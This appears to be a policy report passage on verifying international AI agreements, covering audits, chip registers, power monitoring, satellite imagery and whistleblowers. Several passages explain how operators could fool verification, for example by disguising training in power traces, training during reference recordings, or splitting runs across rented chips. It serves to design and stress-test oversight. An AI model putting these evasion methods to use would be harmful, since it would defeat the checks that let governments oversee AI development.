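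For years, China refused to let the US accounting board inspect the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. A 2020 US law required those companies to be removed from American exchanges if the refusal continued. Beijing agreed to inspections in 2022, and a team from the board spent about two months in Hong Kong reviewing the work of two firms. It found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined. China agreed only because its companies stood to lose a great deal, and the inspections covered company accounts rather than frontier technology.

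Foreign observers could also attend a domestic audit of an AI developer. They would see whether the auditors were free to ask any question, whom the company kept away from them, and how it reacted to awkward questions. The observers could learn this without access to the model. Their presence would make it harder to stage an audit, although a company that knew when they were coming could prepare.

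### Protecting what auditors see

Developers have reason to fear leaks from evaluators. Evaluators who hold one company's secrets are attractive targets for thieves, and many also work with its rivals. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither incident exposed sensitive information but treated both as near misses.

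Anthropic addresses the risk by keeping the METR team small and separate from the rest of METR, under an enforceable contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise documents that no auditor may read. Summaries would add a source of error, and a suspicious government would want to know who built the AI system.

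Admitting officials of a rival state would still be unsafe, because that state might value an algorithm more than the audit. A domestic auditor could instead examine the secret material and give the foreign government its conclusions, with a list of what it had left out. Under Transluce's similar agreement with OpenAI, the public receives an edited report and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full one. Under a treaty, a few officials whom both sides trusted could receive the full report. Evaluators' right to disclose whether redactions affected their conclusions would also be worth copying, because the foreign government would learn when it was relying on trust alone, without learning any secrets.

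### Auditing State A's developers

State A requires an independent body to test its AI models, and one such body tested all five. Suppose each developer chose and paid this body, and its contract ended when it delivered the results. It had no reason to test the models again after release, so it never learned that one developer had changed two of them. A foreign government would receive five truthful reports, but two would describe versions that no customer uses.

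State A could correct much of this without letting any foreigner see a model. It could collect a levy from both developers, appoint the auditors itself, and give the auditors a legal right to return unannounced and examine the released versions. The auditors should also read each developer's internal incident log, which, unlike public filings, would help explain why one developer has never reported anything. If that developer's log were empty, that would be some evidence that nothing had happened. If it were full of incidents, the developer would have broken the 15-day rule.

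The foreign government would still need a way to check the auditors. After the five releases, it could choose some of the models at random and ask a team acceptable to both governments to repeat the tests on them.

| Models that the joint team retests | Chance of including at least one of the two altered models |
|---|---|
| One | 40% |
| Two | 70% |
| Three | 90% |

Retesting two models would give a 70 percent chance of including an altered one, slightly above the 67 percent that deterrence required in the harder example. The chance of detection is lower, because the second test may miss a dangerous change or repeat the first test's mistakes. If the developer had altered only one model, the chance of including it would be 40 percent. With so few models, the two governments might do better to retest all five for the most serious dangers and choose models at random when testing for other dangers.

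State A may resist choosing models by lot, because it could not prepare the chosen models in advance. It would lose less secrecy than it might expect, because a joint team could run its tests on the developer's own computers and take away only the scores. The team would need the developer's agreement or a court order to test a model used only within the company. Neither the auditors nor the joint team would find a model at an undeclared facility, because the draw would include only declared models.

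## Counting computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips running for months. A verifier that knows where the chips are and how they have been used can therefore look for models that developers trained secretly and left out of their reports. Researchers call this compute accounting. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the design that much of the later work builds on.

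### Why chips can be counted

Advanced chips are easier to count than code or trained models, which anyone with access can copy any number of times without leaving a trace on the original. Each chip is a physical object in one place at a time, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle count every new AI chip before anyone could hide it.

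The IAEA checks nuclear programmes in a similar way. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the agency's safeguards centre on measuring and tracking all of a state's nuclear material, supported by seals, cameras and inspections. Shavit adds that centrifuges, like AI chips, have both harmless and dangerous uses, because the same ones can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

Enrichment changes uranium, so an inspector can measure a sample afterwards, whereas a chip looks the same before and after a prohibited training run. An AI verifier therefore has to account for how chips are used over time as well as how many there are. Chips also give off no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them as they might detect smuggled plutonium.

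### From chips to operations

The number of operations in a training run is

chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40 percent of that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Chips | Time | Operations | Compared with State A's threshold of 10^26 |
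|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | About a third |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | Equal |
| 8,000 | One year | 1.0 × 10^26 | Equal |
| 50,000 | 90 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | Over one and a half times |

Even a small error in a register could leave out enough chips to exceed State A's threshold. If a register of one million chips is wrong by 5 percent, the missing 50,000 chips could exceed it in 90 days. A developer willing to wait a year would need only 8,000 chips, or 0.8 percent of the register.

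Public knowledge is much less precise than that. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million untraced. At the speed in the example, a million chips could perform 3.1 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, 31 times State A's threshold. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary small owners, and a cheat would have to gather and connect them first. But a verifier that started a register today would begin with many more untraced chips than it could tolerate.

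### A register from factory to data centre

In Shavit's design, inspectors record each chip at the factory and follow it through cutting, packaging and delivery. If chips disappear on the way, the last recorded holder is responsible. An international directory then links each chip's serial number to its owner, who must report any sale or loss.

Keeping such a directory accurate is difficult because chips pass through many hands. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some buyers get Nvidia's chips from server makers, and others from distributors who supply a large network of small resellers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has records of companies' past exports, but these do not show which chips are in a building now.

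An inspector can visit a declared site and compare serial numbers with the list, but a 2026 American indictment shows how this check can fail. Prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers replaced equipment they had already shipped with non-working replica servers that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the identity of the people they meet and confirm that the equipment works. Inspectors can also identify a powered-on chip by a secret key stored inside it, which is harder to fake than a sticker.

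Inspectors could instead ask owners to send in chips whose serial numbers the bureau picks at random. Each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. If 5 percent of the chips on a register were missing, 60 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.8 percent were missing, it would take about 370 requests for the same chance. These requests would barely disturb the owners. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, the owners of a million chips already remove about 4,500 a year.

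A third check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have built a rough version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. A network of servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips, passed a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously in March 2026.

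An owner can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer. Making it seem closer is harder, but an unusually fast private line would help, and a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from anywhere. The method also does not work while chips are in a crate or a warehouse. None of the three checks can find chips that were never registered.

### Logs and sample recomputation

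Once the verifier knows where the chips are, it needs to know what they computed. Shavit proposes that each chip's built-in software should occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory, at moments the operator cannot predict. The operator would keep the copy, and the verifier would get only its digital fingerprint, like those State A's regulator could use to compare tested and released models. The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the training data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.

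An inspector who finds a fingerprint on a chip can ask for the transcript that explains it. To check that the transcript is genuine, the verifier chooses two neighbouring intermediate versions of the model, starts from the earlier one, repeats the training steps with the declared data and compares the result with the later one. The two need not match exactly, because tiny hardware differences can change the result even when the transcript is genuine. The verifier repeats only a few segments, which takes less computing than a second full training run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check that would let customers confirm how a company trained or ran a model for them.

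Random inspections could catch a large run by examining a small fraction of an owner's chips. Shavit considers an owner of 100,000 chips who secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year to perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If each chip saves a copy about every ten days, inspectors who examine 60 chips a year have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one with evidence of the run. For an owner of 10 million chips, they would need to examine about 6,000.

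Finding smaller runs requires many more inspections. Shavit estimated that finding a run of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips, which would roughly double the estimate if nothing else changed. These odds of detection also apply only to runs at least twice as large as the threshold. A copy saved before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove that the run crossed it, because the developer might have stopped there.

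The method has several technical weaknesses. Researchers have fooled early versions of the recomputation test with false transcripts. A developer could make forgery harder by sending the verifier a fingerprint of its training data before the run begins. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run. Shavit would also exempt chips that do unrelated work, such as climate modelling, until someone finds a reliable way to distinguish that work from AI training.

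The verifier also has to show that no large run is missing from the logs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose adding up the chip time that verified records don't account for. Suppose a data centre in State A has 40,000 chips, which gives it 3.6 million chip-days over 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 2.9 million chip-days. If the verifier confirms the logs for 3.3 million, the remaining 0.3 million would be enough for only about a tenth of such a run.

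If ten data centres each have enough unexplained computing time for a tenth of a training run, together they have enough for a whole one. The verifier must therefore add up the unexplained time across every site that could cooperate. The more chips a country has, the smaller the unexplained share must be.

### Reading power use

Unlike logs, a power meter outside the chip does not depend on the operator's own equipment, and training draws power in a recognisable pattern. In 2026, researchers tested how well a verifier could use that pattern when the operator tried to disguise it.

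*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari, used readings from sensors inside the chips. This method requires no new hardware, but an operator who controls the software could replay old readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran seventeen models and did other work. They then tried to disguise training, which was hardest to detect when they mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary answers to users.

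In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded only permitted work and treated anything unlike it as suspicious, so the verifier did not have to anticipate each way of cheating. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a single meter for a whole data centre. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, and the meter can detect this rhythm. The researchers had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated the power use.

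| Study | What the verifier measures | Typical result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own sensors | 98% accuracy on average | 43% against the hardest disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% against the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with permitted work | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes | Caught none when the reference recordings were set up badly |
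| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | Caught at least 96% of undisguised runs | Missed up to 73% of five-minute observations, but caught at least 87% of runs over a day |

Kimpson's monitor failed without any obvious sign. It raised no alarm on permitted work and appeared to function well. An operator could deliberately cause a similar failure by running some training while the verifier makes its reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training. Testing the monitor with openly declared training did not reveal the problem.

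False alarms would also be hard to manage at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A prohibited run would trigger alarms on many chips at once, so a verifier would have to look for alarms that coincide.

Disguises can still help the verifier because they make training less efficient. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale training, the best one against the data-centre meter required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. A cheat who needs that much more compute gains less and must hide more chips or run them for longer.

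Power readings are much less informative about how many operations a chip performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy cost of one operation on an Nvidia A100 chip varied about 25-fold, mainly with the precision of the numbers. An operator can therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. The researchers built pairs of runs that used the same energy, although one of them also did hidden work equal to 41 percent of what the chip could do at full speed in that time. By their calculation, the hidden share could not exceed 116 percent. (It can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.)

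The limit falls to 5.9 percent if the verifier also repeats the declared work on its own chips, knows the monitored chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work resembles an ordinary language model. No verifier can yet confirm the clock speed reliably. If the 5.9 percent limit applied to a million of the chips in the earlier example, it would still allow 4.6 × 10^26 hidden operations in 90 days, although the researchers measured single chips and did not calculate a limit for whole facilities.

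### Checking records without revealing secrets

Some of these checks could expose secrets that a state wants to protect. Harack and colleagues propose a scheme in which the verifier never sees the underlying data. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces fingerprints of the data and code used there, and the verifier stores these fingerprints. The developer later loads the encrypted data into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the results. The verifier can also keep its tests secret so the developer cannot prepare for them.

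The fingerprints could come from the AI chips themselves. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can read. It is designed to protect customers' data from the computer's owner, and a verifier could adopt it without waiting for new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the versions it examined did not yet cover work spread over several AI chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. A rival state would also have to trust the manufacturer, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

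Separate devices on the network cables avoid that problem. The two sides could build them together from older, simpler chips, and Harack and colleagues think this could take as little as several months. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed such a device for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. It would fingerprint everything that enters or leaves, and remove details of timing and addressing that could carry hidden messages. The developer could read every signal the device sends to the verifier to confirm that none reveals secrets.

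The verifier would then check random samples of the fingerprinted records. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there were. Their device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, provided that guards also stopped anyone from carrying it out on a disk, but it would not prevent the training itself. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

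Baker and colleagues recommend using several such systems at once. Their three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. (Three other layers rely on people, including whistleblowers.) In a full version, each layer could verify compliance alone. The layers are fairly independent, since a secret weakness in the chip design would not affect a power meter. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

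Scher and Thiergart offer a cruder alternative, arguing that states can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. Inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to ensure that none leave. States could also limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Training across many chips requires a constant exchange of very large updates, whereas answering users mostly means sending text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections but only a slow line to the outside could serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. The verifier would need to inspect the cables but not any code.

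A verifier starting work in December 2026 could use inspections, serial numbers, export records and cameras. It could also run trials of location checks and power probes, but would have to treat the results as weak evidence. The network gateway and the neutral data centre are still only designs.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling removes chips from the count, but a user can also gain computing power without buying or moving any. A company in one country can rent chips in another and control them over the internet. The register would correctly show who owns the chips and where they are, but not who is training a model on them.

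The United States tried to close this gap in its export controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under such a rule, who uses a chip matters more than where it is, and an inspector cannot identify the user by looking at a server.

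Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity a cloud company provides to each customer, and checking whether a customer's declared purpose fits its ordinary business. A small property firm that rents 5,000 chips, for example, would deserve a closer look. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and the check on declared purpose as weak, because a determined buyer can set up a plausible company.

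A treaty would also have to settle which state is responsible for rented chips. Suppose a developer in State A rents 5,000 chips in each of seven countries and manages to train one model across them. Together the 35,000 chips could pass 10^26 operations in 90 days. No host country would see more than a seventh of the run, and none of it would appear in State A's register. The verifier would discover it only if all seven hosts reported large customers by name and someone added up the figures. Long-distance training is less efficient today, but Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that developers will largely overcome this, so they would also monitor small data centres.

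Avellar and Grunewald also warn against relying too heavily on visits to declared sites. The IAEA did so in its early safeguards, which contributed to its failure to discover Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a state, including information from outside the declared sites.

### What even a complete count would miss

Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a model that once required 10^26 operations would need 1.25 × 10^25, and training it in 90 days would take 4,000 chips instead of 32,000. If State A lowered its threshold to keep up, the rule would cover more developers and inspectors would have to check many more chips. In Shavit's calculation for an owner of 100,000 chips, the number of yearly inspections rises from 60 to 771 when the training run that inspectors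 must detect shrinks from 1.3 × 10^26 to about 10^25 operations.

Researchers still disagree about where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four included a threshold above which training would be prohibited, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. About 320 of the chips in the earlier example could exceed the lowest threshold in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to be able to control known chips even at low thresholds, but consider hidden facilities much harder to deal with as they get smaller.

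Counting also comes too late for a model that already exists. Once a model's weights have been released or stolen, anyone can copy them without detection. Running a finished model requires much less communication between chips than training it, so people can often run one on unregistered hardware. Shavit leaves personal computers out of the scheme because monitoring them would mean policing what ordinary citizens do at home.

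In State A, a complete count could confirm that the two developers had trained five models above the threshold and that too little computing time remained for a sixth. The count would include even a model that a developer kept for internal use, which public filings usually omit. But it would not show whether anyone had tested the models, or why one developer had never reported an incident. It would probably also miss the changes that one developer made to two of its models after their tests. If each change took 1 percent of the original training compute, the developer would need about 320 chips for 90 days. The unexplained time in a single data centre of 40,000 chips would allow far more than that.

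The verifier could detect those changes if the chips that serve customers also saved fingerprints of the model in their memory, for comparison with the tested version. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar check that uses confidential computing to prove that the model under test is the one in use. Either method could reveal that State A's customers were using an untested version, but a match would not show whether the test was any good.

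## Evidence gathered without the state's cooperation

Compute accounting works only if the state under review opens its data centres and hands over its records. A verifier can collect other evidence from abroad through satellite images, trade records, published models and people who know what a developer has done. The state cannot veto this evidence, and most of it does not come from the developer's own count, so a verifier can use it to check official reports.

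### Measuring a data centre from above

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated its computing power. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips, which give off much more heat than ordinary servers. They estimated that four finished buildings in the other zones could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment, based on the type, size and number of cooling units on them.

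They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In some images, moving fans had left coloured smears, and in one, water vapour seemed to hang above a cooling tower. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in operation by August 2026. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's running record of the site, assumes that the racks are about 76 percent full, a figure reported for the surrounding district, which leaves an estimated 170 megawatts in the three buildings.

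Satellite images cannot show the chips, so Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated sales to infer which chips were available four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these would be equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. By this estimate, Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

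The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom. Part of the uncertainty comes from the cooling model, whose results can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed, as TechSpot reported. This uncertainty would matter a great deal to a treaty that capped each country's total computing power, but hardly at all for State A's threshold, because even 36,000 H100s, at the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, could perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

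Horinger was also never hidden. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and a local government announced the completion of one building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group finds sites through news and earlier research as well as satellite images, so it could miss a project that nobody has written about. The case is better evidence of how well outsiders can measure a known site than of how well they would find a secret one. It also suggests how much warning construction gives, since the first building was running 20 months after clearing began. But Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images, so its dates can be weeks or months late.

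A treaty partner would want to repeat the analysis of satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its methods but not detailed instructions for reading the images.

### Where satellites stop working

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Such a facility needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but a large array of cooling towers, which few buildings of that size have. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

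The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, whose automatic classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. If they do not, a cheat could stay below 10 megawatts and still break State A's rule, because 8,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations in a year.

These estimates also assume nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if it were actively concealed, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A state could put the chips underground and generate its own electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

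### The odds of finding a hidden project

Electricity records can extend the search to smaller sites, though a foreign verifier would need the host state's help to get the records. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how many inspections it would take to find a secret training run spread across many small "islands" in the United States.

The smallest island in the study has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households use. It runs day and night, so an island with its own meter would stand out from ordinary businesses, which use much less power when they are closed. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has found hidden loads of about this size. Cannabis growers were stealing its electricity at some 4,000 sites, and it cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

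A careful cheat would put the island behind the meter of a business that already uses at least five times as much power. Electricity records would then only narrow down the possible hosts, and inspectors would have to visit them. Parshall calculates how many visits would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one island within two years. The two-year limit is based on the assumption that a slower run would not be worth starting, because better chips and methods would overtake it. In many scenarios, the workload is similar to that of the American workplace safety agency, which makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

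A simplified version shows how the size of the run affects the search. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would take about 20,000 H100s two years. This version assumes that smaller runs need proportionally fewer chips, splitting a run loses no efficiency, 100,000 businesses could each hide one island, and inspectors recognise any island they visit.

| Secret run | Islands of 16 chips | Random inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
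|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 1,250 | About 240 |
| 10^26 operations | 125 | About 2,400 |
| 10^25 operations | 13 | About 21,000 |

Splitting a large run across many sites offers limited concealment, because inspectors need to find only one of them to learn that something is wrong. Putting all 20,000 chips in one place would leave only one site to find, but that site would draw about 32 megawatts, and only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide a load that size.

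Parshall's model leaves out electricity generated off the grid. It suits a government looking for cheating by private actors, but if State A's government were running the secret project, it could falsify the electricity records and steer inspectors away.

For its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project supposed that China began secretly diverting chips a year before a deal with the United States. It estimated that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 percent interval, and it assumes that both governments act competently. It would amount to about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. The estimate covers only the diversion, so someone might still discover the project later. In a list of topics for further research, Larsen (2026) acknowledges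 that the *Plan A* team's intuitions about covert projects differed and that the team remains very uncertain.

### Trade records, accounts and published models

A hidden project must obtain chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates of how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The first, based on indictments and press reports about chips that had left legal trade, had a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second, based on the number of black-market sellers in China and their likely sales, had a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

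The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same chips may appear in both. The first also depends on a guess that authorities and journalists have noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips. Epoch AI based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

Trade records are most useful when an investigator can compare them with another count. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is a good reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing processors went to China.

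Company accounts allow a similar comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's working buildings and their equipment cost $6.4 billion. A listed company could hardly spend that much without its investors noticing, but a government could hide it in a military budget.

Anyone can also test a model that State A's developers have released. If the model's file is public, a verifier can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the recorded fingerprint of the tested version. If customers can only use the model online, the verifier can repeat the independent body's tests and compare the scores. A large difference might reveal that one developer altered two models after their tests, although different tools or instructions could also explain it. Repeating the tests every month could expose later changes. However, a developer that recognised the verifier's account could give it a safer version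 than other customers receive.

These methods reveal little about models that State A's developers use only internally. A model whose developer skipped the safety test runs on the same chips and draws the same power as one that passed. Satellite images and customs records also would not show that State A's regulator has never opened an investigation.

### What insiders can reveal

Staff know whether a developer skipped a test or a manager told the regulator to ignore a problem. Baker and colleagues propose a scheme with three layers that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

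Inspectors could interview employees separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so states could start using them quickly. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Insiders can also support an honest developer, and a United Nations policy brief suggests that legal protection would let employees credibly confirm what their employer says about its AI.

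The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Staff and contractors can go straight to the authorities, and an employer who dismisses a whistleblower has to prove that it had another reason. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers only if they are employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. It also requires the largest developers to offer their staff an anonymous internal channel. In May 2025, US senators proposed broader federal protection in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. China's State Council issued guidance in 2019 telling regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations, but China has no dedicated whistleblower law for AI staff.

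These rules protect people who report to their own authorities, but not people who report to a foreign government. A Chinese engineer who reported to a foreign government could face charges under the state secrets law, and an American engineer could face charges of stealing trade secrets. A treaty would therefore have to name a body that employees could legally report to. Baker and colleagues favour reports that are narrow in scope and not public, which would also make it easier for a state to agree.

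### Two programmes that stayed hidden for years

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, while secretly expanding a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not settle the question. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

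If the programme had an average of 20,000 staff between 1975 and 1989, one senior insider defected in about 280,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 0.4 percent chance of being exposed each year. If each employee instead had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of coming forward each year, the annual chance of exposure would be 63 percent. The chance of exposure may therefore depend more on how dangerous it is for employees to talk than on how many of them know the secret.

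Iran's case moved faster once it became public. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. An American research institute published commercial satellite images of the sites that December, and the head of the IAEA visited Natanz in February 2003. The rules that then applied to Iran did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the construction alone was not clearly a breach. Inspectors then found undeclared material and experiments. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had been developing uranium enrichment for 18 years.

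Inspectors learned where to look from the announcement, and other governments could use the satellite images to check part of it themselves. Inspectors were still needed to establish what Iran had done, which they did by taking samples and asking questions.

### Using intelligence without revealing its source

An intelligence agency may learn of a hidden site from an intercepted message, or from an agent whom the state would imprison or kill if it caught them. A verifier can use such information to decide where to look, then base its findings on what it sees there. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed a similar arrangement for chip smuggling, in which American intelligence agencies would pass leads to export enforcement officials.

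Officials can also show sensitive evidence to a small group. In February 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The agency's samples already conflicted with North Korea's declaration, so it demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused and soon announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors never learned what they would have found there, but other governments could discuss the refusal openly.

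Secret evidence is hard for outsiders to check, and it can be wrong. Before the Iraq war, American officials relied on an informant code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. A review body could allow secret information to trigger an inquiry but never to serve as the only basis for finding a breach. It could also mix visits prompted by tips with randomly chosen ones, so that the state could not tell them apart.

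Suppose an engineer in State A tells a foreign intelligence agency that a developer changed two models after their tests. If the verifier asked only about those two, the developer might work out who the source was. The verifier could instead ask both developers for the fingerprints of the tested and released versions of all five models. The two mismatches would be evidence of the changes, and the verifier could use it without mentioning the engineer.

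## What rival states have accepted and what experts think they would accept

A verifier can ask for those fingerprints only if State A has agreed to provide them. The United States and China have not promised each other anything that specific. Their leaders met three times between May and November 2026 and agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other about incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

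### The US-China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They came with different aims, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as being about security and technology. China seemed to see them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship.

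At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold new talks on AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and the Asia Society counted the planned talks among the summit's most important results. The Chinese announcement mentioned only a dialogue, but according to the think tank Brookings, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a more concrete "protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors".

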